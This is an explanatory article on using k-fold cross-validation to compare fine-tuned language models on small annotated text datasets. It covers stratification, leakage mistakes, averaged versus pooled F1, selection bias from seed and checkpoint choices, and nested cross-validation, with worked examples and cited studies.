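# Cross-validation for comparing fine-tuned language models on small annotated text datasets, and the variance it leaves unreported

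## What a comparison of fine-tuned models on a small dataset asks

Cross-validation estimates how well a predictive model will do on data it was not trained on. An analyst divides a dataset into parts, trains a model on all parts but one, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. Researchers who classify texts rely on it because many of them have only a few hundred or a few thousand hand-labelled texts, too few to set aside a large share for testing. They usually publish a table that lists each language model with its mean score, and sometimes a standard deviation. Readers tend to assume that the model with the highest mean is the best. Whether they should depends on what the means estimate and how much they would change if someone repeated the study.

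### Fine-tuning, seeds and scores

Most models in such tables are transformers. A transformer is a neural network that represents each piece of a text as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates each list using the others. Its developer first pretrains it on a very large body of unlabelled text, typically by training it to predict missing or following words. Pretraining fits the network to the language in general but not to a particular task, such as sorting court rulings by outcome. The researcher therefore adds a classification layer, a small set of new weights that turns the network's numerical summary of a text into one score per class. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

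Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on labelled examples of the task. A program goes through the examples in small batches, compares the model's predictions with the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) distinguishes two families of model. Encoders such as BERT process a whole passage at once and classify it through an added layer. Decoders such as GPT and Qwen generate text and classify by writing the name of a class, so they can also write something that matches no class. For models with billions of weights, researchers often use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of inserted matrices, typically under 1% of the total weights.

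Training is partly random. The new layer starts with random weights, the examples arrive in random order, and dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. These random values come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. Two runs on the same texts with different seeds produce different fitted models.

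To score a fitted model, a researcher needs a held-out test set of labelled texts that were not used to train it. Accuracy is the share of these texts that the model labels correctly. It can be high even if the model never predicts the rare classes, so many researchers prefer macro F1. For a single class, precision is the share of texts assigned to the class that belong to it, and recall is the share of texts belonging to the class that the model assigns to it. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the unweighted mean of F1 over the classes.

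The benchmark in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) shows how accuracy and macro F1 can differ. Experts sorted 1,000 pairs of Chinese government directives into five classes according to what the later directive did to the earlier one. The most common class, "irrelevant", contains 271 pairs whose directives concern different policies. A program that always answers "irrelevant" has an accuracy of 27.1%, but its macro F1 is 0.085 because its F1 is about 0.43 on that class and zero on the other four.

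A standard deviation measures how far the members of a group of numbers typically lie from their mean. A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, such as a reported score, over imagined repetitions of the whole study with new texts. Suppose one fitted model would label 80% of all texts of its kind correctly. Its measured accuracy on *m* independent test texts has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / *m*), which is 3.7 percentage points for 120 texts, 1.6 for 600 and 0.8 for 2,400. A test set of 120 texts is therefore too small to detect a gap of two points reliably.

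### Why the datasets are small, and why people still fine-tune

Labels take expert time to produce. For *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, researchers recruited fifteen clinicians over two years to judge the tone of intensive care notes, but ten of them quit. Annotating 300 notes took around 15 months, and the planned pilot became the final dataset. Less specialised annotation is faster, but the effort involved still limits the size of a dataset. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), trained temporary workers spent eight weeks annotating social media texts. Each text took so much effort that the researchers had to discard most of those they had collected, leaving 1,838 in the final dataset.

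*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports costs of about £0.41 per example for crowdworkers, with three annotators per example, and a fraction of a cent for a self-hosted language model. But expert annotation from scratch is still expensive in that analysis, and few experts are available. Most small datasets are ones that depend on expert judgement.

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, list typical sizes among well-known text datasets: 207 items in ACI-Bench (medical conversations), 510 in CUAD (contracts), 1,000 in the expert-labelled part of PubMedQA (biomedical questions) and 1,409 in SciFact (scientific claims). They also found that, among the most used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public machine learning repository, more than half have fewer than 1,000 samples.

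People still fine-tune small language models partly because, on some tasks, they outperform large commercial models that work from a written instruction alone. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, October 2026) describes a system that the tutoring company Preply uses to track its learners' English. The system identifies which of 34 grammar concepts a learner attempted, marks the exact words, and judges whether the use was correct. On 689 utterances with human-adjudicated labels, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion weights found 85.2% of the annotations when concept, words and judgement all had to match. With prompts alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 76.0% and GPT-5.4 found 62.9%. The fine-tuned model also had higher precision. On a second set of 2,977 utterances, nearly all containing errors, the three models found 80.9%, 72.4% and 58.7%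 respectively.

The training set was large, with about 187,000 examples that GPT-5.4 had written or reviewed, and the human labels were used only for testing. Celikik and colleagues trained each configuration once, so they couldn't measure how much the scores would change with another seed, and they warn against reading much into small differences. The 0.8-billion-parameter model's nine-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol would probably hold with a new seed, but its lead of 1.5 to 2 points over a fine-tuned model five times its size might not.

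Fine-tuning also outperformed prompting with smaller training sets. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in five-fold cross-validation, training on about 800 of their directive pairs at a time, and it scored a macro F1 of 0.634. The best score from four leading 2025 models was 0.420 when prompted without examples and 0.445 with five worked examples. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) classified the reasons why scientific papers cite one another. On one dataset, the weakest of five fine-tuned runs scored 0.639, above the best prompted result of 0.617.

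Prompted models sometimes do better. When Huynh and Pham looked for signs of anxiety in Reddit posts, a prompted commercial model had the highest F1 on the anxiety class, 0.846, but an encoder with only 110 million weights, fine-tuned on nearly 30,000 posts, reached 0.831. Newer prompted models may shift the balance on any of these tasks. But fine-tuned models score close enough to the best, and are cheap enough to run, that the choice among them matters.

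### Three questions behind one table

If a table shows one fine-tuned model with a higher mean score than another, a reader might conclude that a particular fitted model is more accurate, that one training method produces better models on average, or that it usually produces the better model. These are separate claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrated the first two with a pair of products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains one classifier and ships it in the instrument, so it cares only about the accuracy of that fitted model. A company that sells an e-mail program with a junk-mail filter has to choose a learning procedure, because the filter goes on learning from the messages each user flags and there will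 be as many fitted models as users. A learning procedure is everything that turns a training set into a model, including the pretrained weights, settings, any tuning, the stopping rule and randomness.

A paper that recommends one pretrained model over another to people who will train it on their own texts is in the junk-mail company's position. What it needs is the average performance of each procedure at a given training size. Eve and colleagues define this target as an expectation over training sets, random states and test data. For accuracy, and with *A* standing for the procedure, it reads

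$$\mu_A(n) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{A(D,s)(x) = y\}\,\big]$$

Here *D* is a training set of *n* texts from the population of interest, *s* is a seed, and *A*(*D*, *s*) is the fitted model that comes out of one run. The pair (*x*, *y*) is a new text with its label. The expression in brackets equals 1 if the fitted model labels the new text correctly and 0 if it does not. Working outwards, the formula averages over all new texts, which gives the true accuracy of one fitted model, then over all seeds, and then over all training sets of that size. Procedure *A* is better than procedure *B* on average if μ_A(*n*) is larger than μ_B(*n*). (Macro F1 is not an average over single texts, so for macro F1 the innermost part becomes the score on a whole test set.)

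If *D* and *s* are fixed at the training set and seed actually used, only the inner average remains, which is the quantity of interest to the blood-cell company. It is easy to estimate from a separate test set when labelled data is plentiful. Dietterich observed that when data is scarce, researchers commonly use the accuracy of the training procedure instead and assume that their own fitted model is about as good as the average model the procedure produces.

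Cross-validation mainly estimates how well a fine-tuning procedure performs on average across training sets, whether or not the researcher intends it. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for linear regression by ordinary least squares, the estimate tracks this average error better than it tracks the error of the model fitted to the data at hand. Under their assumptions, once the inputs are known, the estimate carries no information about whether that particular fit is good or bad. The proof does not extend to transformers, but *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) interprets the estimate the same way for prediction models in general. This interpretation also suits fine-tuning for a practical reason, since five-fold cross-validation produces five fitted models per procedure, and the one a researcher finally uses is often a sixth, trained on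 all the texts.

Scores depend on *n*, the training set size in the formula, and rankings can too. When Chang and colleagues varied the number of training pairs, their macro F1 rose from 0.448 with 50 pairs to 0.550 with 200 and 0.634 with the full 804. In experiments on real data, Eve and colleagues found that the order of two procedures can change as the training set grows.

The last claim is that one procedure usually scores higher than the other. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, write this as P(*A* > *B*), the probability that *A* scores higher than *B* when the data split, the seed and other arbitrary choices vary. They estimate it by running both procedures on multiple splits and calculating the share on which *A* scores higher, regardless of the margin.

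Mean scores and win counts can favor different procedures when some runs fail, meaning that they score about the same as always guessing the most common label. A procedure that occasionally fails can have the lower mean because one very low score can outweigh several good ones. It can still win on most splits because each failed run loses only one comparison. For example, if a procedure scores 83% in nine runs out of ten and 50% in the tenth, its mean is 79.7%. A procedure that always scores 81% has a higher mean but loses nine of the ten comparisons.

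Eve and colleagues fine-tuned two encoders, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 Yelp reviews at a time. XLM-RoBERTa was usually better but occasionally failed badly, so BERT had the slightly higher mean even though a single split put XLM-RoBERTa ahead in roughly 70% to 85% of repetitions. Averaging over twenty splits instead of using one raised the share of repetitions that put BERT ahead from 24% to 56%, which is still only a little better than a coin toss.

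The right comparison depends on what the user would do about a failed training run. A user who trains once and can't tell whether the run failed has good reason to care about the mean score across runs. If the user would instead check the model on a few held-out texts and retrain after a failure, the evaluation should include those steps, since they make failures less common.

### An invented example

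Consider an invented study. A researcher has 600 labelled documents and wants to compare two pretrained models, A and B. The researcher divides the documents into five folds of 120 and fine-tunes each model five times, each time on 480 documents, leaving out a different fold for testing. The ten runs give these numbers of correct labels out of 120:

| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Total of 600 | Mean accuracy | Fold standard deviation |
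|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96 | 101 | 93 | 99 | 97 | 486 | 81.0% | 2.5 points |
| Model B | 96 | 97 | 91 | 95 | 95 | 474 | 79.0% | 1.9 points |

The fold standard deviation measures how widely the five fold scores spread around their mean. Model A's fold accuracies are 80.0%, 84.2%, 77.5%, 82.5% and 80.8%, with a mean of 81.0% and a sample standard deviation of 2.5 points. A published table would omit the fold scores and show only 81.0 ± 2.5 for Model A and 79.0 ± 1.9 for the other model.

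A labelled twelve more documents correctly, led on four folds and tied on the fifth. But the two ± ranges overlap, and all ten runs used the same 600 documents, divided into folds only once. To judge whether A is better, the researcher needs to know whether it would still lead with new folds, new training seeds or a different set of 600 documents.

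## K-fold evaluation of a fine-tuned model, step by step

The ten counts in the invented study are useful only if a fold's 120 documents had no influence on the model that labelled them. Most steps of a cross-validation are meant to prevent that influence. The rest ensure that both models label the same documents and that other people can recompute the scores.

1. Choose the number of folds, *k*. Assign every text to one fold at random, keeping the share of each class about equal across folds. Save the assignment and use it for every model.
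2. For the first fold of the first model, load the pretrained weights afresh and add a new classification layer. Record the seed.
3. Divide the other *k* − 1 folds into a training part and a smaller inner validation part.
4. Fine-tune on the training part. After each epoch (one pass through the training part), save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, and score it on the inner validation part. Stop when the score has not improved for a set number of epochs, and return to the best checkpoint.
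5. Predict the labels of the held-out fold, once.
6. Store one row per text with its identifier, fold, seed, true label, predicted label and the probability of each class.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the remaining folds, then for the remaining models.
8. Calculate all scores from the stored rows.

In the invented study, step 3 sets aside 15% of the 480 documents (72) for inner validation and leaves 408 for training. After ten runs, the file has 1,200 rows, one for each model's out-of-fold prediction on each document.

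Studies set the validation part aside in different ways. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) used seven folds, one for testing, its neighbour for validation and the other five for training. It also tested a support vector machine, an older method that needs no early stopping, and added the validation fold to that model's training data. The support vector machine therefore learned from six sevenths of the texts, and the neural models from five sevenths. This is fair if the question is which procedure makes the best use of a fixed set of labels, because needing validation texts is a real disadvantage of the neural models. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of patient outcomes, instead used the same inner 15% for validation with both the neural model and the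 tuned baselines. Eve and colleagues accept any such arrangement as part of the learning procedure, provided that everything it uses comes from the training set.

### Why the folds are stratified

Folds are stratified when each class has nearly the same share in every fold as in the whole dataset. If 10 of the 600 documents belong to a rare class, stratification puts two of them in each of the five folds. A random division leaves at least one fold with none about 47% of the time, and recall for that class is then undefined in that fold. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, point out that a study covering many classes or datasets is likely to have such a fold somewhere. They add that exact stratification is impossible when one text can carry several labels. It also fails when a class has fewer texts than there are folds.

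Stratification matters less when the classes are balanced and the model has learned the task. When Eve and colleagues stratified the splits of a balanced image dataset, the scores of three networks varied about as much as before. A fourth network often gave nearly every image the same label, so its accuracy depended on that label's share of the test fold, and stratification halved the variance of a single split's accuracy. Failed runs of a language model also give nearly every example the same label, so stratification can help there too, and it takes no extra effort.

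### Mistakes that inflate the score

The most damaging mistake is to load the pretrained weights once, before the loop over folds, and keep training the same model. The first run trains on folds 2 to 5 and gives a valid score on fold 1. The second run tests on fold 2 but starts from weights already fitted to that fold. By the fifth run, the model has trained on fold 5 in all four earlier runs, so its score there partly reflects labels it was trained on. A fold 1 score well below the others is a warning sign, but a table of means doesn't show it. Creating the model inside the loop prevents this problem. The optimiser, which adjusts the weights, should also be created there because it keeps running averages from earlier batches.

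Another mistake is to use the test fold to choose when to stop training. A run of ten epochs produces ten checkpoints. If the researcher keeps the one that scores best on the test fold, part of its lead is luck on those 120 documents, and the published score includes that luck. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, classify any data used to choose the stopping point as development data, whatever researchers call it.

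The same rule applies to everything a program estimates from the texts before training, such as a list of informative words. Baygin and colleagues illustrate it with 60 randomly labeled cases, each with 10,000 meaningless features. Accuracy is 93.3% when an analyst picks the most predictive features using all 60 cases and then cross-validates, but it falls to 51.7%, about what guessing would achieve, when the analyst picks them again within each training set.

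A comparison can also go wrong without any leak if the models label different texts. *HausaMovieReview* (Zanga, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2025) compared classical classifiers with fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on 5,000 YouTube comments about a Hausa-language series. The paper describes ten-fold cross-validation for all models, but it reports the decision tree's accuracy of 89.7% as a mean over ten folds, and BERT's 79.7% and RoBERTa's 76.6% on a "final held-out test set". The tree's ten-point lead might well hold if all the models were tested on the same comments, but readers can't compare the models comment by comment.

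### A protocol with 900 Reddit comments

Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed the steps closely in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*. They collected Reddit comments on three claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false: that one couple owns almost all the water in California, that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach, and that a man's tattoos prove he belonged to the gang MS-13. For each claim they labelled 300 comments, of which 100 spread the claim, 100 corrected it and 100 did neither.

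The study compared two fine-tuned encoders, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT, with seven models that received no training on the task. All nine used the same five folds, stratified by topic and class. Each fold contained 60 test comments per topic, which left 240 for training, and 36 of those (15%) formed the inner validation set. Training ran for up to ten epochs but stopped early if macro F1 on the validation set did not improve for two epochs. The best checkpoint then labelled the test fold. All runs used one fixed seed.

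The description suggests that the researchers trained each encoder separately on each topic, which makes 2 encoders × 5 folds × 3 topics = 30 runs. If they also trained each encoder on all three topics together, that adds 10 runs.

RoBERTa had a macro F1 of 0.62 and DistilBERT 0.59. With general labels such as "spreads misinformation", the best model that was prompted rather than fine-tuned, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.50. The design supports this comparison well, because all three models labelled the same 900 comments and the encoders had not trained on the comments they labelled. With more detailed labels for each topic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.57, about five points behind RoBERTa. But Lee and colleagues wrote those labels after reading the annotated comments, so the prompted models benefited from the test data in a way the encoders did not.

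The design can't show whether RoBERTa is better than DistilBERT. The three-point gap comes from one partition and one seed, and on the tattoo claim DistilBERT led by 0.61 to 0.56. Each fold had only one run per model and topic, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the seed from that of the texts, and they say their ± figures for the encoders mix the two. The choice of checkpoint was also noisy, because one comment out of 36 changes validation accuracy by 2.8 points. This noise doesn't inflate the score, because the test fold wasn't used to choose the checkpoint.

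The scores also do not apply to Reddit at large. The three classes are equally common only because the researchers sampled them that way, and each topic contains a single claim. Comments from the same thread may appear in both the training and test folds, which could make the test easier than one on new threads.

### Choosing the number of folds

With *k* folds, every model trains on (*k* − 1)/*k* of the data, and the score describes a model trained on that many texts. More folds bring the training set closer to the full dataset but require more runs. For the 600 documents and two models of the invented study, the options look like this:

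| Folds | Training texts per run | Left after a 15% validation part | Test texts per fold | Runs for two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 255 | 300 | 4 |
| 5 | 480 | 408 | 120 | 10 |
| 10 | 540 | 459 | 60 | 20 |
| 600 | 599 | 509 | 1 | 1,200 |

Because models usually improve with more data, cross-validation tends to understate the score of a model trained on the full dataset. This bias is larger when the learning curve, the graph of score against training size, is steeper. Between 200 and 804 training pairs, the macro F1 of Chang and colleagues' model rose by about 4.2 points per doubling. At that rate, a model trained on a full dataset would score about 1.3 points more than one trained on four fifths of it, and 0.6 points more than one trained on nine tenths. Moving from five folds to ten would remove about 0.7 points of bias but require twice as many runs.

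When two models are compared, even this small bias largely cancels if both improve at a similar rate. Baygin and colleagues recommend starting with five or ten folds. They warn that adding folds does not necessarily make the estimate steadier, because the training sets overlap more and the test folds shrink.

If the models improve at different rates as training data is added, their ranking can depend on the size of the training set. *QR-LoRA* (2025) compared full fine-tuning with two versions of LoRA, one of them the paper's own QR-LoRA, on MNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs. With 2,000 training examples, full fine-tuning led both versions by about four points. With 10,000 it was level with QR-LoRA, and with 50,000 QR-LoRA had the highest accuracy.

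Reversals also occur at the sizes typical of hand-labelled datasets. In *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained simple linear classifiers on news in 16 languages used in Africa. One procedure used only labels in the target language, and the other added labelled news from the other 15 languages. For Igbo, the added data raised macro F1 from 0.606 to 0.682 with 100 target labels, but lowered it from 0.790 to 0.758 with 400, and still lowered it with all 1,356. English showed the same reversal between 100 and 400 labels. With only two or three examples per class, fine-tuning may do worse than prompting. In *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026), a model given the examples in its prompt beat two fine-tuning methods by a wide margin on two datasets, but its advantage was concentrated at those sizes.

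When two models swap rank as the training set grows, the swap is sometimes noise. In *Train After You Measure* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 0.8 billion weights predicted several properties of one user's e-mails. For two of those properties, it beat a much simpler baseline by fewer than three e-mails at some training sizes between 100 and 400 labels, but trailed it when trained on all the labels.

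In the invented study, the increase from 480 to 600 training documents is small, so the ranking of A and B is likely to reverse only if they are nearly equal. A reader who plans to train on 3,000 documents has much less reason to rely on the ranking. A paper should therefore state the training size next to the score.

### Leave-one-out, repetition and random splits

Leave-one-out cross-validation makes every text its own fold. It uses nearly all the data for training, but with 600 documents and two models it takes 1,200 runs. Researchers therefore rarely use it for fine-tuning unless the dataset is tiny. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned LLM Model For Medical Transcription* (2026) used it on seven clinical dialogues in Finnish, training on six and testing on the remaining one in each of seven runs. The average still covers only seven dialogues, as it would with any choice of folds.

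Leave-one-out also prevents stratification, which can make a failed run score below chance. Suppose two classes have 300 documents each, and fine-tuning fails, producing a classifier that always predicts the most common label in its training set. Holding out one document puts its class in the minority, 299 to 300, so the classifier gets every document wrong and scores 0%. In stratified five-fold cross-validation it would score 50%.

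Repeated cross-validation runs the k-fold procedure again on new partitions. Three repetitions of the invented study would take 30 runs and give three out-of-fold predictions per document from each model. The researcher would then see how much the mean depends on how the documents happened to be split. As Baygin and colleagues stress, repetition adds no new cases, and it can't correct a split that puts related records in different folds.

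Random repeated splitting, also known as Monte Carlo cross-validation, does not use folds. For each split, the program draws a new random test set, say 20% of the texts, and trains the model on the rest. The number of splits no longer depends on the size of the test set, so a researcher can stop after seven splits or continue to forty. But some texts are tested more often than others. After five such splits of the 600 documents, about 197 would still not have appeared in a test set, and after twenty, about seven. Eve and colleagues used this design for their main experiments and found that repeated five-fold cross-validation was about as precise.

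### Averaged and pooled F1

Once the predictions are in, a researcher can calculate F1 in each fold and average the results, or pool all out-of-fold predictions and calculate it once. For accuracy with folds of equal size, the two methods agree. For F1 they can differ widely, as Forman and Scholz showed with a real classifier on 1,504 news texts, 15 of which belonged to the class of interest:

| | Texts in the class | Correctly found | False alarms | F1 |
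|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Fold 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 89% |
| Fold 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 38% |
| Fold 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 50% |
| All folds pooled | 15 | 14 | 19 | 58% |

The mean of the four folds' F1 scores is 69%, eleven points above the pooled figure. A third method, which averages precision and recall over the folds and then combines them, gives 73%. The mean differs from the pooled figure because F1 equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses), and this denominator changes from fold to fold. Averaging the scores gives each fold a quarter of the weight, however many errors it contains. The 13 false alarms in fold 3 can therefore lower only that fold's quarter of the mean, whereas the pooled calculation counts every false alarm equally.

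To find out which calculation comes closest to the true F1, Forman and Scholz simulated ten-fold cross-validation a million times for a classifier whose F1 they had set at 80%. Pooled F1 was almost unbiased. For rare classes, averaged F1 came out too low, because a fold in which the classifier never predicts the class counts as zero. Some programs skip such folds, which makes the result too high. In another of their examples, the same predictions gave 77% when pooled, 67% when averaged, and 89% when averaged without the fold that scored zero.

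The choice between averaging fold scores and pooling predictions can change which model scores higher. Suppose 15 of the 600 documents in the invented study belong to a rare class, three in each fold. Model A finds two of the three in every fold and produces one false positive each time, so its F1 for the class is 0.67 by either method. Model B finds all 15 but produces ten false positives in each of two folds and none elsewhere. Its fold scores are 1, 1, 1, 0.375 and 0.375, which average 0.75, eight points above A, but its pooled F1 is 30/50 = 0.60, seven points below A.

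Balanced classes reduce the problem but do not remove it. When Lee and colleagues gave the untrained model BART-MNLI more specific labels for the tattoo claim, its macro F1 rose by 0.002 when calculated on pooled predictions and fell by 0.006 when averaged over folds. Both changes are negligible, but they have opposite signs even though the predictions are the same. The same issue arises when combining topics. BART-MNLI scored 0.33 when the researchers pooled the three topics within each fold and 0.29 when they averaged the topics' separate scores.

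Pooling is less suitable for the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random member of a class gets a higher score for that class than a random non-member. Each fold has its own fitted model, and one model's scores may be generally higher than another's. In one example from Forman and Scholz, AUC averaged 92% within folds but was only 80% when they ranked the scores from all folds together. They recommend the average, whereas Baygin and colleagues generally prefer a pooled curve because they consider it more transparent. The average is the better choice for separately fine-tuned models, unless the user needs scores from different runs to be comparable. A researcher who stores the predictions can report either figure, and readers can check it.

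### The model that goes into use

After the five runs, most researchers train a sixth model on all 600 documents. This final run still needs a stopping rule. The researcher can again set aside some documents for validation, or train for a fixed number of epochs, such as the median of the best epochs from the five runs.

Cross-validation did not test this sixth model. Model A's 81.0% estimates how well the procedure performs with 480 training documents. The sixth model was trained on more data and will probably do slightly better, but it comes from a single training run, which can fail. As Baygin and colleagues note, assessing the final model itself requires a separate test set that was not used in its development. Fifty newly labelled documents would be too few to confirm 81%, but they would usually reveal a model that always predicts the most common label.

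Another option is to keep all the fold models. *Analysing Knowledge Construction in Online Learning* (2025) averaged the class probabilities from its ten fold models to label new texts. Cross-validation doesn't test such an ensemble either, because each annotated text was used to train nine of the ten models. An ensemble usually does at least as well as a typical member, so the cross-validated score is probably a conservative estimate of its performance. However, labelling each new text takes ten times as much computation as with a single model.

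Keeping only the fold model with the highest score and quoting that score is a poor idea. Model A's best result, 84.2%, came from fold 2. Model B also did best on fold 2, so those 120 documents may have been easier to classify.

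## Tuning and checkpoint choice inside the folds

Model A's accuracy on fold 2 was 3.2 points above its mean over the five folds. Anyone who picks the best of five scores should expect a gap, and chance alone makes it about this big. Suppose *m* scores are independent and come from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest of them exceeds the mean of that distribution by *a*_m × σ, where

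$$a_m = m\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The integral weights each value *x* by the chance that one score equals *x* while the other *m* − 1 fall below it. The factor *m* appears because any of the scores can be the highest. The result is 0.56 for two scores, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With a fold standard deviation of 2.5 points, the best of five folds should be about 2.9 points above the mean.

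The same arithmetic applies whenever a researcher tries several options and publishes the highest score. Selection bias is the inflation in that score that comes from using the same data to choose the best option and to evaluate it. Suppose that runs differing only in their seed have a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher who trains with ten seeds and reports the best result raises the score by an average of 1.54 × 2, or about 3 points, without improving the model. With five seeds, the gain is 2.3 points, which is more than Model A's lead over Model B.

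In practice, candidates' scores are rarely independent, because the candidates label the same texts. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), since noise shared by all candidates doesn't change their ranking. Candidates may also differ in real quality, so tuning can be well worth doing even when the winning score is too high to trust. Suppose the true accuracies of ten settings have a standard deviation of 2 points and measurement adds noise of the same size. The best measured score then lies about 4.4 points above the average setting, of which 2.2 points are real improvement and 2.2 are overstatement.

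### Where the choices come in

A researcher who tries four learning rates and three numbers of epochs has 12 configurations per model. If the researcher runs all 12 through the same five folds and publishes the best mean, they are using the labels of the same 600 documents both to choose the configuration and to evaluate it.

Choosing a checkpoint on the test fold has the same effect within every run. Suppose all ten checkpoints are about 80% accurate, and for any two of them, only one is right on about four of the 120 test documents. Their scores then have a correlation of about 0.9, and picking the best one adds about 1.8 points. Averaging over the five folds doesn't reduce this gain, because the researcher picks the best checkpoint in each fold. Choosing a single number of epochs for all five folds, by its mean score, adds only about 0.8 points because the choice is based on 600 documents.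 Early checkpoints are usually worse than late ones, so fewer than ten have a realistic chance of being picked and the actual gains are smaller.

Choosing a seed is more doubtful than choosing a learning rate, because a seed that worked well on one training set may not work well on the next. Researchers also select configurations without a grid search. If they are unhappy with a table of results, raise the maximum text length and rerun the cross-validation, they have tried two configurations, even if the paper mentions only one.

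Keeping the best fold's model does not inflate a published score if that score is computed on texts outside the folds. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, describe a system that filters Chinese web pages to collect training text for language models. They fine-tuned small encoders to rate the pages, ran five-fold stratified cross-validation, and kept the model from the fold with the best validation score. They also used the validation score to decide when to stop each run, so the best score reflects two rounds of selection. Their published scores instead come from the 5% of annotated pages they had set aside before building the training sets. A drawback of keeping one fold's model is that it had trained on only four fifths of the available examples.

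### Measured gains on 2,047 datasets

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much several kinds of selection add to a score. For each of 2,047 two-class datasets, with a median of about 1,900 rows, Roth compared a correct five-fold cross-validation with a version that contained one deliberate flaw, and recorded the difference in AUC. The main models were logistic regression and random forests. The datasets are tabular, and Roth calls the application to text an open question.

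| Flaw | Mean gain in AUC | Datasets with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of ten configurations by test score | 0.040 | 92% |
| Reporting the best of ten seeds | 0.045 | 92% |
| Using test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 | 76% |

Scaling the features on the whole dataset before dividing it, a mistake that textbooks warn against, made no measurable difference.

Only part of the gain from choosing configurations is bias. The correct version used one configuration picked at random from a pool of 19, so the flawed version also gained by finding a better model. When Roth repeated the experiment with 100,000 rows per dataset, where scores contain little noise, the gain was still 0.035. Correct tuning would have achieved most of that gain too.

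The figure for seeds needs more caution, because a second experiment in the same paper gives a much smaller one. There, the best of ten seeds gained 0.016 with random forests and nothing with logistic regression, which has no randomness for a seed to change. Roth cites both figures and does not reconcile them. The seeds in the first experiment may also have changed the division into folds, but the paper doesn't say so. The smaller figure is the safer one, since it belongs to a named model and grows with the number of seeds almost exactly as the arithmetic for normal scores predicts:

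| Seeds tried | Expected gain in standard deviations | Predicted gain in AUC if the standard deviation is 0.0103 | Roth's gain with random forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Selection gains shrink as datasets grow. Roth cut 239 of the datasets to fixed sizes and measured the gains again. Taking the best of ten seeds gained 0.137 with 50 rows, 0.084 with 200, 0.056 with 1,000 and 0.059 with 2,000. Choosing among configurations gained 0.115 with 50 rows and 0.053 with 2,000. At 5,000 rows, the gain from seeds was only 0.007, and Roth concludes that it vanishes around that size. But noise in a score falls with the square root of the number of rows, so going from 2,000 rows to 5,000 would reduce the gain from 0.059 to about 0.037, not 0.007. The results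 for 5,000 rows and above also come from only 152 larger datasets, so the drop may reflect the change in datasets more than the change in size. Many text studies have a few hundred rows, and at that size the gains were large in every version of the experiment.

### Nested cross-validation

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, used cross-validation to tune two kinds of classifier on simulated datasets. Each dataset had 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 random features unrelated to the classes, so the true error of any classifier was 50%. The cross-validated error of the best setting averaged 37.8% for a method that compares each sample with the class averages, and 41.7% for a support vector machine. On more than a fifth of the datasets, this estimate was over 20 percentage points too low.

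Accuracy scores from forty samples are very noisy. Their standard error is 7.9 points at 50% accuracy, compared with 1.6 points for 600 documents at 80%. If the settings were equally varied, the bias with 600 documents would be about a fifth as large, but that is still around two points, as much as Model A's lead.

The remedy that Varma and Simon tested is nested cross-validation, which treats tuning as a part of training and repeats it inside every training set. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician M. Stone had already described the same procedure. It works as follows:

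1. Divide the dataset into outer folds and set one of them aside.
2. Divide the remaining texts into inner folds.
3. For each configuration, run an ordinary cross-validation on the inner folds and note the mean score.
4. Take the configuration with the highest mean and fine-tune a fresh model with it on all the texts outside the outer fold.
5. Let this model label the outer fold, once, and store the predictions.
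6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every outer fold, then calculate the score from the stored predictions.

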